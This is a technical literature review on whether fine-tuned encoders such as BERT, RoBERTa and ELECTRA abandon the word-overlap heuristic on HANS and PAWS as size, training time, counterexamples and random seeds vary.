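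When ELECTRA only had to decide whether ALSQA questions had answers, it was more accurate on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Model size affected this gap far more than training time did. After one epoch, the gap was 58.1 points for the small model and 18.1 for the large one, while five more epochs changed it by about one point in either direction. All three sizes got about 90 percent of the answerable questions right, but accuracy on the unanswerable ones after one epoch rose from 31.4 percent for the small model to 53.7 for the base model and 71.4 for the large one. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions also rose with size, from 72.3 to 90.3 percent, so the larger models were much better at the task in general.

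With span prediction, ELECTRA's gaps shrank by 5 to 16 points over the five further epochs, but both RoBERTa models' gaps grew slightly. ELECTRA-small finished with a smaller gap than ELECTRA-base (26.0 against 31.2), but it didn't read better. It did worse than ELECTRA-base on both halves of ALSQA, and by a wider margin on the answerable half.

Across all three tasks, the gap was smaller after six epochs in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and smaller in the large model than in the base model in 12 of 14. However, the size of these changes varied widely. On HANS, the gap fell by more than 30 points for every model except BERT-tiny and RoBERTa-large. On ALSQA, where a gap has a standard error of about four points, several of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

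### The reply about the middle of the first epoch

The three models whose gaps did not shrink were ELECTRA-large on the answerability task and the two RoBERTa models with span prediction. Bandel and colleagues reply that the test after one epoch came too late to measure these models' gaps at their largest. They argue that the models had adopted the heuristic by the middle of the first epoch and had already begun to abandon it by the end.

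The paper describes the evidence inconsistently. A footnote says that the gaps were "significantly worse" in the middle of the first epoch, while validation accuracy was similar. The appendix says that the gap was *lower* at that stage, which would contradict the argument. "Lower" is probably a slip, because the appendix then reports that ELECTRA-large's gap fell by 3.7 points between the middle of the first epoch and the end of training. The appendix gives no such figure for RoBERTa.

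The 3.7-point drop implies that ELECTRA-large's gap was about 22.5 points in the middle of the first epoch. It was 18.1 at the end of that epoch and 18.8 after six. A drop of that size is within the sampling error of a test with 365 questions. If the drop is real, all of the improvement came in the second half of the first epoch, and the next five epochs added nothing. That fits the idea that models learn shortcuts early and then rely on them less, but it does not support training for longer. The researchers also chose the new comparison point after seeing that the planned one did not show the trend.

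### A checkpoint is not a finished run

The design has another limit, which also affects the HANS results. The "early" models are snapshots taken after one epoch of six-epoch runs, when the learning rate was still at 89 percent of its peak for BERT and RoBERTa and 83 percent for ELECTRA, whose schedule had no warmup. In a run planned to last one epoch, the rate would have reached zero by then.

The snapshot has had larger updates in total than the finished one-epoch model, but it has not had the final small updates in which a model's weights settle, so it is not simply a less trained version of that model, either. The learning rate summed over the first epoch of the long BERT and RoBERTa schedule is 0.78 of what a full epoch at the peak rate would give, compared with 0.50 for a complete one-epoch run.

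A six-epoch model has trained on each example five more times than its own snapshot after one epoch, and its learning rate has fallen to zero. Either difference could reduce the gap. Large updates might keep overwriting what the model learns from a few unusual examples, until the updates become small enough for that learning to last. If so, some of the improvement would come from the falling learning rate, and a one-epoch run whose learning rate also fell to zero would already show that part.

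Separate runs of one, two, four and six epochs, each with its learning rate lowered to zero by the end, would settle this. So would continuing training from the one-epoch snapshot while lowering the rate to zero. This problem affects comparisons between sizes less, because the base and large models of a family followed the same schedule. But a comparison after one epoch shows which model learns faster and doesn't establish which would end up better.

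A later experiment offers a hint. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for three epochs and averaged ten runs. The models answered "entailment" for 94.7 percent of HANS examples. Exactly half of HANS is entailment, so the gap follows from that share alone:

gap = 2 × 94.7 − 100 = 89.4

These runs were complete, so if they used the usual decaying learning rate, the decay alone did not remove the shortcut. The comparison is loose because the figure covers all three HANS heuristics and the training code differed, but it suggests that the extra epochs themselves matter.

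### Replications on the same encoders

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, came closest to an independent replication. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (which reuses the same weights in every layer) on MNLI for four epochs and tested them on all of HANS after each epoch. They report average accuracy over the two HANS labels. Guessing and relying entirely on the heuristic both score 50 percent on this measure.

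Bhargava and colleagues agree that better performance on HANS requires longer fine-tuning, which barely changed the larger models' accuracy on MNLI. In their main setup, large models also scored higher on HANS than base ones, with 77.8 percent against 69 for BERT, 82.1 against 77.7 for RoBERTa and 70.5 against 69.2 for ALBERT. They concluded that size helps only above a threshold, because the four small BERTs, with 4 to 42 million parameters, all scored between 50 and 52.3 percent.

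The large drops in the gap that Bandel and colleagues found for BERT-mini and BERT-medium do not conflict with this, because after six epochs the two models' average accuracies on the overlap part of HANS were 49.5 and 52.3 percent. The threshold is not a fixed number of parameters, since ALBERT-base has about 11 million, as many as BERT-mini, and did as well as BERT-base.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that the choice of training software could matter as much as the factors they were studying. BERT-base averaged 54 percent on HANS with a widely used software library and 69 percent with their own code and similar learning rates. MNLI accuracy was about 84 percent in both cases. This 15-point gap makes it risky to compare HANS scores across papers and is a reason to prefer studies that follow the same runs over time, as Bandel and colleagues did.

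Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tracked BERT through fine-tuning and saw the same order of events. In-domain accuracy leveled off early, and accuracy on the inconsistent HANS examples began to rise much later. The rise was uneven across example types. By the end, BERT got 86.7 percent right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object ("The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor"), but only 33 percent on cases such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran," which does not entail "The actor ran." Swaps belong to the overlap part of HANS, which Bandel and colleagues used, and "if" sentences belong to the constituent part. The overlap part may therefore show more improvement than HANS as a whole.

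The pattern was similar for RoBERTa and the text generator GPT-2, although GPT-2 lost some accuracy on the consistent examples late in training. The effect was again smaller on paraphrases. BERT reached 91.2 percent on QQP but only 14.8 percent on the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that the improved BERT still depended on parts of the network that detect repeated words, so it may not have abandoned the heuristic.

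Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) got less encouraging results in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained base-sized models on MNLI for five epochs, using Bandel and colleagues' batch size and the lower of that study's two learning rates, and averaged five runs. On all of HANS, BERT-base got 97.7 percent of the consistent examples and 32.4 percent of the inconsistent ones right, a gap of 65.3 points. RoBERTa-base scored 98.7 and 50.1 percent, a gap of 48.6 points. Both gaps are well above the 18.5 and 21.2 points in the 2022 study, though some of the difference must come from the harder parts of HANS.

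The harder parts cannot explain all of it. The overlap pairs make up a third of the consistent examples, so even if BERT-base had made all its mistakes on them, it would have got 93 percent of them right (3 × 97.7 − 200). In the 2022 study it got 62 percent right. A very similar setup therefore did not reproduce the sharp loss of accuracy on consistent pairs, which accounted for almost half of the fall in BERT-base's gap.

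A result from August 2026 also shows that ordinary fine-tuning can leave the heuristic in place. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI. They then removed surface cues from MNLI examples while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the models' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six. Word overlap was among the shortcuts they found.

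### Larger and newer models

Evidence beyond these encoders is more about model size than training time. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) compared more than 20 models of different sizes and designs, using several kinds of test, including contrast sets, in which small edits to an example change the correct answer. They concluded that larger size alone did not make the models adequately robust. This result is consistent with the finding that larger models use word overlap less, but it is a reason not to generalize that finding to other weaknesses.

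Results for text generators are mixed. GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, scored 82 percent on HANS when Min and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning, about the same as RoBERTa-large in Bhargava and colleagues' 2021 experiments. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got only 39.2 and 45.1 percent of the inconsistent HANS examples right. These results are stronger evidence about small training sets than about how long to train, but they suggest that newer models do not automatically avoid shortcuts.

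The claim about longer training seems to be untested on newer encoders. Delbari and Pilehvar warn that their findings may not hold for newer models, because they studied only BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. No published study appears to track the heuristic gap from epoch to epoch in an encoder released since 2024, such as ModernBERT, an updated BERT-style model trained on far more text.

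## The view that rare counterexamples in the training data drive the decline

Tu and colleagues offered an explanation for why shortcut use declines with training two years before Bandel and colleagues reported the decline. The overlap heuristic usually gives the right answer on MNLI and QQP, but the training data for each contains a few counterexamples, on which it gives the wrong answer. Tu and colleagues argue that an encoder learns these slowly and then applies what it has learned to diagnostic sets such as HANS. On this view, pre-training helps because it lets an encoder generalize from very few counterexamples. If the training data had none, neither pre-training nor extra epochs should remove the shortcut.

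### Counting the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs in MNLI (0.19 percent of the dataset) that are not entailments even though every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In QQP, they found 247 pairs (0.07 percent) that have exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. With batches of 32, a model sees one such pair about every 17 steps on MNLI and every 46 steps on QQP.

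The count of 727 pairs in MNLI is far higher than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found using what looks like the same criterion. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from details such as how each paper treated punctuation or "neutral" pairs. Some of the 261 are the kind of pair that HANS tests. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

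However, 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model could handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated, without learning anything about word order. The number of examples that could teach a model to pass HANS is therefore smaller than either count.

### Slow learning over 20 epochs

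Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples leveled off around the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth, improving by more than 30 percent.

MNLI's non-entailment pairs with at least 80 percent overlap are a broader group than the 727. BERT's training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, longer than the average loss over all training examples. Accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs of the same kind also rose until about the tenth epoch, so BERT was learning something that applied to new examples, not just memorizing the training pairs.

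These results fit the simplified calculation given earlier, in which counterexamples keep changing a model after it has learned the typical examples. They are harder to reconcile with the theory of Marty and colleagues, which does not predict that repeating the same data will weaken a shortcut.

### Removing the counterexamples

The timing alone doesn't show that the counterexamples cause the improvement, so Tu and colleagues trained models without them. They ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of the top-ranked pairs. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. With 6.4 percent removed, most pre-trained models scored close to 50 percent, no better than a BERT trained from random weights. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of random examples left accuracy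 on HANS unchanged.

This is strong evidence that high-overlap counterexamples matter as a group, but weaker evidence that the 727 with full overlap do. If the 6.4 percent refers to the whole training set, it comes to about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the number with full overlap. Removing so many also makes the heuristic more reliable on the remaining data. The models may have done worse because they lost examples from which they could learn the real rule, because the shortcut worked better, or both.

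### Training on several tasks at once

Tu and colleagues ran a narrower removal experiment as part of their work on multi-task training, their proposed remedy. In this setup, one encoder learns from several datasets at once, with a separate classifier head for each. To improve paraphrase detection, they trained models on QQP together with MNLI, HANS and SNLI, an older inference dataset with 549,000 pairs. To improve inference, they combined MNLI with SNLI, QQP and PAWS. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

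| Model | HANS, MNLI only | HANS, several datasets | PAWS-QQP, QQP only | PAWS-QQP, several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 68.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples changed by a point or less. Multi-task training did not help RoBERTa on HANS, perhaps because RoBERTa already generalizes well from MNLI's counterexamples.

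The diagnostic sets in the mixtures contributed less to the gains than MNLI and QQP did. Leaving HANS out of the paraphrase mixture lowered BERT's PAWS-QQP accuracy by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. In the inference mixture, leaving out QQP lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, while leaving out PAWS lowered it by 3.6.

Tu and colleagues then removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, about one training pair in 1,600, and retrained BERT on the combined datasets. Accuracy on PAWS-QQP fell from 45.9 to 38.2 percent, eliminating most of the gain from multi-task training. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3 percent. Removing MNLI's 727 counterexamples had about the same effect as removing 727 random MNLI pairs. The extra datasets therefore seem to help mainly by helping the model learn more from QQP's own counterexamples.

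The QQP experiment is better evidence for the role of rare examples than the MNLI experiment, because the researchers removed so few pairs and accuracy on QQP stayed at 91.3 percent. But they tested only BERT-base with multi-task training and did not track how the effect changed across epochs.

### Why PAWS improves less than HANS

If counterexamples drive the improvement, they should also explain why models improve much less on PAWS-QQP than on HANS. QQP has only about a third as many counterexamples as MNLI, and Tu and colleagues argue that QQP's are also harder to learn from. For example, a model has to recognize that "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" changes meaning when "poor" and "rich" are swapped.

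To test this, they trained models directly on the two diagnostic sets, using up to 11,990 examples of each. Every model quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out HANS examples. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose slowly and only approached 90 percent with all the examples. Since nearly 12,000 examples were not enough to master PAWS-QQP, 247 are unlikely to be.

The length and complexity of PAWS sentences also matter. BERT and RoBERTa were both less accurate on PAWS-QQP when sentences were longer or more nested. Tree diagrams of the grammar of PAWS sentences average 11.4 levels in height, compared with 7.5 for HANS.

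Part of the contrast comes from how HANS was built. It has only 30 templates, so a model can do well by learning them. McCoy and colleagues had shown this in 2019 by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. But when they left out the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, BERT got none of those right. It had probably replaced one shortcut with another by learning from the remaining passives that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

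Overall accuracy on PAWS-QQP is also a poor measure of progress, because a model can raise it by answering "not a paraphrase" more often. BERT trained from random weights scored 40.6 percent, compared with 36.1 percent for pre-trained BERT, although it was almost eight points worse on QQP. Tu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so it is unclear how much of the multi-task gain comes from distinguishing them better.

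### Why the overlap part of HANS improves most

Tu and colleagues found a similar contrast within HANS. BERT-base scored 75.8 percent on the lexical overlap part, 59.1 on the constituent part and 52.7 on the subsequence part, where 50 percent is chance. They attribute the difference to the training data, MNLI, in which 85 percent of the 727 counterexamples contradict only the broad overlap heuristic.

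McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. Of these, 72 also contradict the subsequence heuristic, and 58 of those 72 contradict the constituent heuristic too. Each part of HANS excludes examples that belong to a narrower heuristic, so the matching counts are 189 (261 − 72) for overlap, 14 (72 − 58) for subsequence and 58 for constituent. The table compares these counts with the accuracies that Tu and colleagues measured on all examples and those that Ravuru and Srivastava measured in 2026 on heuristic-inconsistent examples alone.

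| Part of HANS | Counterexamples in MNLI | BERT / RoBERTa, all examples (2020) | BERT / RoBERTa, inconsistent examples (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 189 | 75.8 / 88.5 | 9.5 / 80.5 |
| Constituent | 58 | 59.1 / 70.0 | 5.3 / 40.7 |
| Subsequence | 14 | 52.7 / 63.9 | 1.4 / 30.2 |

In all four cases, accuracy increases with the number of counterexamples. The 2026 results also show that BERT-base can still fail almost completely on every part of HANS while RoBERTa-base classifies most of the overlap examples correctly.

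The match could have other causes, since there are only three parts to compare. Many of the 189 overlap counterexamples may be negations of the "I don't care" kind, which do not resemble anything in the overlap part of HANS. The subsequence part may also be inherently harder. McCoy and colleagues note that people make similar mistakes. In an earlier experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" agreed that Jerry had played the violin. Adding varying numbers of subsequence counterexamples to MNLI would help separate the effect of their rarity from that of inherent difficulty.

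### How far the two groups disagree

Bandel and colleagues accept the counterexample explanation and disagree only about the size of the effect. But Tu and colleagues called the benefit of larger models and more pre-training data on PAWS-QQP "marginal". On HANS, they reported gains of 5 to 10 points from these two factors and described the benefit of longer fine-tuning as significant.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the measures. Tu and colleagues report overall accuracy, which on HANS is the average of the scores on consistent and inconsistent examples, while Bandel and colleagues emphasize the gap between those scores. If the score on inconsistent examples rises by 60 points and the other stays the same, the gap falls by 60 points but overall accuracy rises by only 30. If the score on consistent examples falls as much as the other rises, the gap shrinks but overall accuracy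 does not change. This is close to what happened to BERT-base in Bandel and colleagues' results. Between the first and sixth epochs, its gap fell by 75 points, but its average accuracy on the overlap part of HANS rose only from about 50 to 53 percent. RoBERTa-base's gap fell by a similar amount, 69 points, but it became much better at the task, with accuracy rising from about 55 to 87 percent.

The gap can also understate an improvement. After six epochs, BERT-large's gap was only about 4 points smaller than BERT-base's, but its average accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 53 percent for BERT-base.

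The two studies also use different test examples. Tu and colleagues' main HANS score averages all three parts, while Bandel and colleagues used only the lexical overlap part, on which BERT-base scores much higher than its 62.5 percent average.

When the measure and the examples are the same, the two groups' results for RoBERTa-base are nearly the same. On the overlap part of HANS, Tu and colleagues report 88.5 percent accuracy, and Bandel and colleagues' figures give 87.4 percent. On PAWS-QQP, the corresponding accuracies are 42.6 and about 41 percent. For BERT-base, however, the results on the overlap part of HANS differ widely (75.8 against 53 percent).

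Longer training could explain this difference, since Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs and saw improvement until about the tenth. The training software could also explain it, since the two studies used different software. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, switching software changed BERT-base's HANS score by 15 points.

The two groups also measured the effect of training time from different starting points. Bandel and colleagues started after one epoch, when reliance on the heuristic was close to its peak in most models. Tu and colleagues started from previously published results of 53.8 percent on HANS and 33.5 percent on PAWS-QQP, which their BERT-base improved by 8.7 and 2.6 points. Their main results may understate the benefit of longer training, because they selected each final model by its accuracy on ordinary validation examples. That accuracy levels off around the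 third epoch, so some of the selected models may date from before accuracy on HANS peaked.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

If the problem is that counterexamples are rare, extra training on them should help more than extra training in general. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, without specifying the shortcut in advance. They trained a simple classifier that ignores word order and identified 63,390 MNLI examples that it either classified correctly and later got wrong, or never got right.

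The flagged examples include a higher proportion of counterexamples than MNLI as a whole. In the full training set, entailment pairs share more of their words than other pairs do, but among the flagged examples they share fewer.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on the flagged examples alone for three more, with a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9 to 70.5 percent, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4 to 83.1. Three epochs on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6 percent. When the model was trained on QQP, the method raised PAWS-QQP accuracy from 34.5 to 48.8 percent.

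The comparison with random examples shows that which examples a model trains on can matter more than the number of extra steps. It does not rule out a benefit from longer ordinary training, because three passes over 63,390 examples amount to only half an epoch on MNLI. Some of the flagged examples are hard for other reasons, so the gain may not come from counterexamples alone.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, spread the influence of such examples through the whole training set. Their method uses a small BERT to sort training examples into those it gets right (majority) and those it gets wrong (minority). Whenever the main model trains on a majority example, the method mixes in the vector of a minority example with the same label:

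z = (1 − λ) × majority vector + λ × minority vector

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes at least half. For BERT-large, this method raised accuracy from 73.8 to 78.2 percent on HANS and from 42.9 to 59.4 percent on PAWS. Accuracy also rose for RoBERTa, ELECTRA and the text generator GPT-2. These results support the view that ordinary fine-tuning leaves useful information in the minority examples unused, even in large models.

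### Evidence from text generators

Newer evidence that data statistics determine which heuristics appear and disappear comes from a different setting, text generators trained from scratch. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Elazar worked on both this paper and the 2022 study of larger models and longer training.

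The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences that gave correct comparisons. At each checkpoint, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict the network's choices from how often each name had appeared in training so far, the order of the names in the question, and the true answer. They measured how much worse the predictions became when they left out each factor.

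The networks first chose the more frequent name, then favored the first or last name in the question, and finally, in some cases, learned to compare the countries. The share of comparison sentences in the training data determined how far they got:

| Comparison sentences in the training data | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01 percent | Frequency, then position; never the correct rule |
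| 0.1 percent | Frequency, then position; the correct rule from about step 2,500 |
| 1 percent | Frequency, then the correct rule within 1,000 steps |

The frequency heuristic peaked around step 200 in every case. It was much weaker, and the correct rule emerged sooner, when the researchers selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. This selection also changes the text's topics, which may have affected the result. Even late in training on ordinary text, the networks were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name, so they never fully lost the heuristic.

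Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models kept favoring a position, while the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned the correct rule for country size. This evidence is observational because they did not vary OLMo-2's training data.

These findings are consistent with Tu and colleagues' claim that more training does not remove a shortcut when there is too little relevant data. But the comparison sentences are not strictly counterexamples, since a heuristic gives the right answer on many of them. The threshold of about 0.1 percent also cannot be applied to MNLI, where the encoder starts with pre-trained knowledge of language and every example belongs to the task.

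The variety of the examples may matter as well as their number. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small text generators from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

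None of the training questions distinguished the shortcut from the real rule. The only hints came from a second task, in which the models copied statements. Some of these statements had a clause interrupting the main sentence, like "who doesn't sing" above. Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned the real rule. When all the statements had such a clause, most runs learned it. So these models learned the real rule without direct counterexamples, which Tu and colleagues' experiments with encoders give little reason to expect.

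Qin and colleagues then kept the number of copied statements at 50,000 and varied the number of grammatical structures among them. With fewer than five structures, models applied the real rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, accuracy on new sentences fluctuated during training and differed from run to run. With at least 50, models reliably applied the rule to new structures.

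## The view that some runs keep the shortcut they start with

Most of the evidence that shortcuts fade comes from averages and medians, which describe the typical run, but a minority of runs may behave differently. Earlier work had found that the same training procedure can produce encoders with very different scores on HANS. Building on this, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) argue in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that a run can settle early into a region of weight space where models rely on word overlap, and that further training often keeps it there.

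### A hundred runs that differ only in their seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out MNLI examples. Their accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs that contradict the heuristic ranged from about 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 12.

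Every run got at least 93 percent of the heuristic-consistent overlap pairs right, so the average heuristic gap was 68 points. The best run had learned something about word order. Its 55 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a guessing model would also get half of the consistent pairs wrong.

The spread was wide for four of the five sentence types in this part of HANS:

| Type of inconsistent pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
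|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
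| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The runs varied less on the rest of HANS because nearly all of them failed there. Accuracy on the inconsistent pairs was 1 to 14 percent for the subsequence heuristic and 3 to 24 percent for the constituent heuristic.

These differences were hardly visible on ordinary MNLI examples. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1 percent of them. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

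McCoy and colleagues suggested an explanation but did not test it. The loss depends on the model's weights, so one can picture it as a landscape in which training moves downhill. If many low points are equally good for MNLI, the seed may determine which one a run reaches, and at some of them the model may use the overlap heuristic.

The spread also makes small experiments unreliable. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 (12 × √2). One BERT could score 15 points higher than another on these pairs by chance alone.

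### Differences that begin in pre-training

All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT, so they cannot show how much the outcome depends on pre-training. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-base with 25 different seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times. Accuracy on the inconsistent HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training seed.

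They also measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer on these pairs. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed agreed 88.3 percent of the time, and models that also differed in their pre-training seed agreed 81.9 percent of the time. On ordinary MNLI examples, the drop was smaller, from 93.6 to 90.1 percent.

### Testing whether two runs share a basin

Juneja and colleagues tested the landscape explanation on the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues and on 100 BERT-base models that they fine-tuned on QQP. Their method mixes the weights of two finished models, A and B:

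θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

θ_A and θ_B are the two models' complete sets of weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. The researchers tried values of α in steps of 0.1 and measured each mixture's loss on 512 held-out examples from the training task. They used no HANS or PAWS examples at this stage.

If the loss rises in the middle of the line, a barrier separates the two models. The barrier height is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two models' losses:

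BH(A, B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))]

This measure can miss a barrier when mixing also improves the models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. No mixture has a higher loss than the end points, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss dips twice along the line and rises by 0.08 between the dips.

Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line. In this example it is 0.08. A group of models shares a basin if the convexity gaps between them are close to zero.

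The five MNLI models that did best on the inconsistent overlap pairs connected to each other without a barrier, and so did the five that did worst. But lines from one group to the other crossed a region of higher MNLI loss. This was unexpected, because earlier work on image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights end up in a single basin.

The researchers then computed the convexity gap for every pair of models and used spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by the distances between them. It split the 100 MNLI models into clusters of 88 and 12. The QQP models also formed two clusters. The table gives each cluster's mean score in percent, with the standard deviation in parentheses. F1 combines the share of true paraphrases that a model finds with the share of its "paraphrase" answers that are right.

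| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, inconsistent overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |

None of the 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster got more than about 16 percent of the inconsistent overlap pairs right. These models seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The other 88 are more sensitive to syntax, but they tend to follow another shortcut, the constituent heuristic, which requires a model to recognize a clause such as "the actor slept" inside a longer sentence. Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster "generalizing," although its average accuracy on the inconsistent overlap pairs is well below 50 percent.

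### How well the basin predicts shortcut use

A rival explanation is that models relying on word overlap sit in sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Many researchers have linked flat minima to better generalization, though the link is controversial. Juneja and colleagues measured each MNLI model's sharpness and found it a much weaker predictor of accuracy on the inconsistent overlap pairs than the model's position relative to the two clusters.

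Measuring loss on only 256 examples gave a correlation of −0.65 between position and accuracy, and using the full 512 gave a stronger one. Replacing the convexity gap with ordinary barrier height weakened the correlation to −0.49. The distance between two models' weights also produced clear clusters that predicted HANS results, so the barriers themselves may not be what matters.

Cluster membership accounts for about 29 percent of the variance in accuracy on these pairs, as calculated from the two clusters' means, standard deviations and sizes. Most of the rest is variation within the larger cluster. The two-basin account therefore explains why some runs do especially badly, but not why the others vary so much.

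The results for paraphrases are weaker. Cluster membership predicted PAWS-QQP scores, but the clusters' averages differed by only 1.2 points. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would have an F1 of about 44 percent on this test, so neither cluster shows much ability to distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases. The difference between the clusters, relative to the variation within each, was larger on ordinary QQP examples. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the QQP basins may differ in something other than reliance on word overlap.

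They also fine-tuned 48 models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One model was disconnected from all the others and did better than the rest on sentences from new sources. A rare basin is therefore not always worse, although a single model is weak evidence.

Two other results suggest that the clusters depend on the pre-trained model and on how fine-tuning begins. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on the overlap pairs. With BERT, the clusters mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole model, although the HANS scores shifted only slightly. Training the head first gives every run nearly the same starting point, so the head's random initialization may help determine which basin a run enters.

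Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the two kinds of model differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 MNLI models on the inconsistent overlap pairs, and joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. The combined models worked almost as well as the originals when both parts came from the same group. Joining models from different groups significantly reduced accuracy on MNLI, but only when the switch came in the last quarter of the network.

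BERT-base has 12 layers, so the difference lies mainly in the last three. Both kinds of model apparently build similar features in the lower layers but use them differently. A model in the overlap basin may therefore need to change only its upper layers to give up the heuristic, although this does not show that ordinary training will change them. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's image classifiers, by contrast, no single block of layers was responsible for the shortcuts.

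### Whether runs leave their basin

Juneja and colleagues concluded from their 100 QQP runs that basins can trap a run, so a model in the overlap basin may not reach the larger one just by training longer. They repeated the clustering at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked each model's position. Models in the overlap cluster that were close to the boundary tended to drift toward the larger cluster, while models near the center of either cluster moved even closer to that center. The researchers also concluded that a run's position early in training may predict which heuristic it ends up with.

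This evidence is limited because the QQP runs lasted only three epochs and their learning rate fell toward zero by the end. A model may stay in its basin because its updates have become tiny, rather than because a barrier holds it there.

QQP is also a poor dataset for finding runs that give up the heuristic, because it has only about a third as many counterexamples as MNLI, and counterexamples may be what makes a model give the heuristic up.

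The clusters differ clearly in shortcut use on MNLI, but the paper tracks models over time on QQP, where the two clusters have nearly the same PAWS scores. The paper doesn't report whether an MNLI run with a low HANS score keeps that low score as training continues. The tracking also measures the models' positions relative to each other, so a model could rely less on word overlap without changing clusters.

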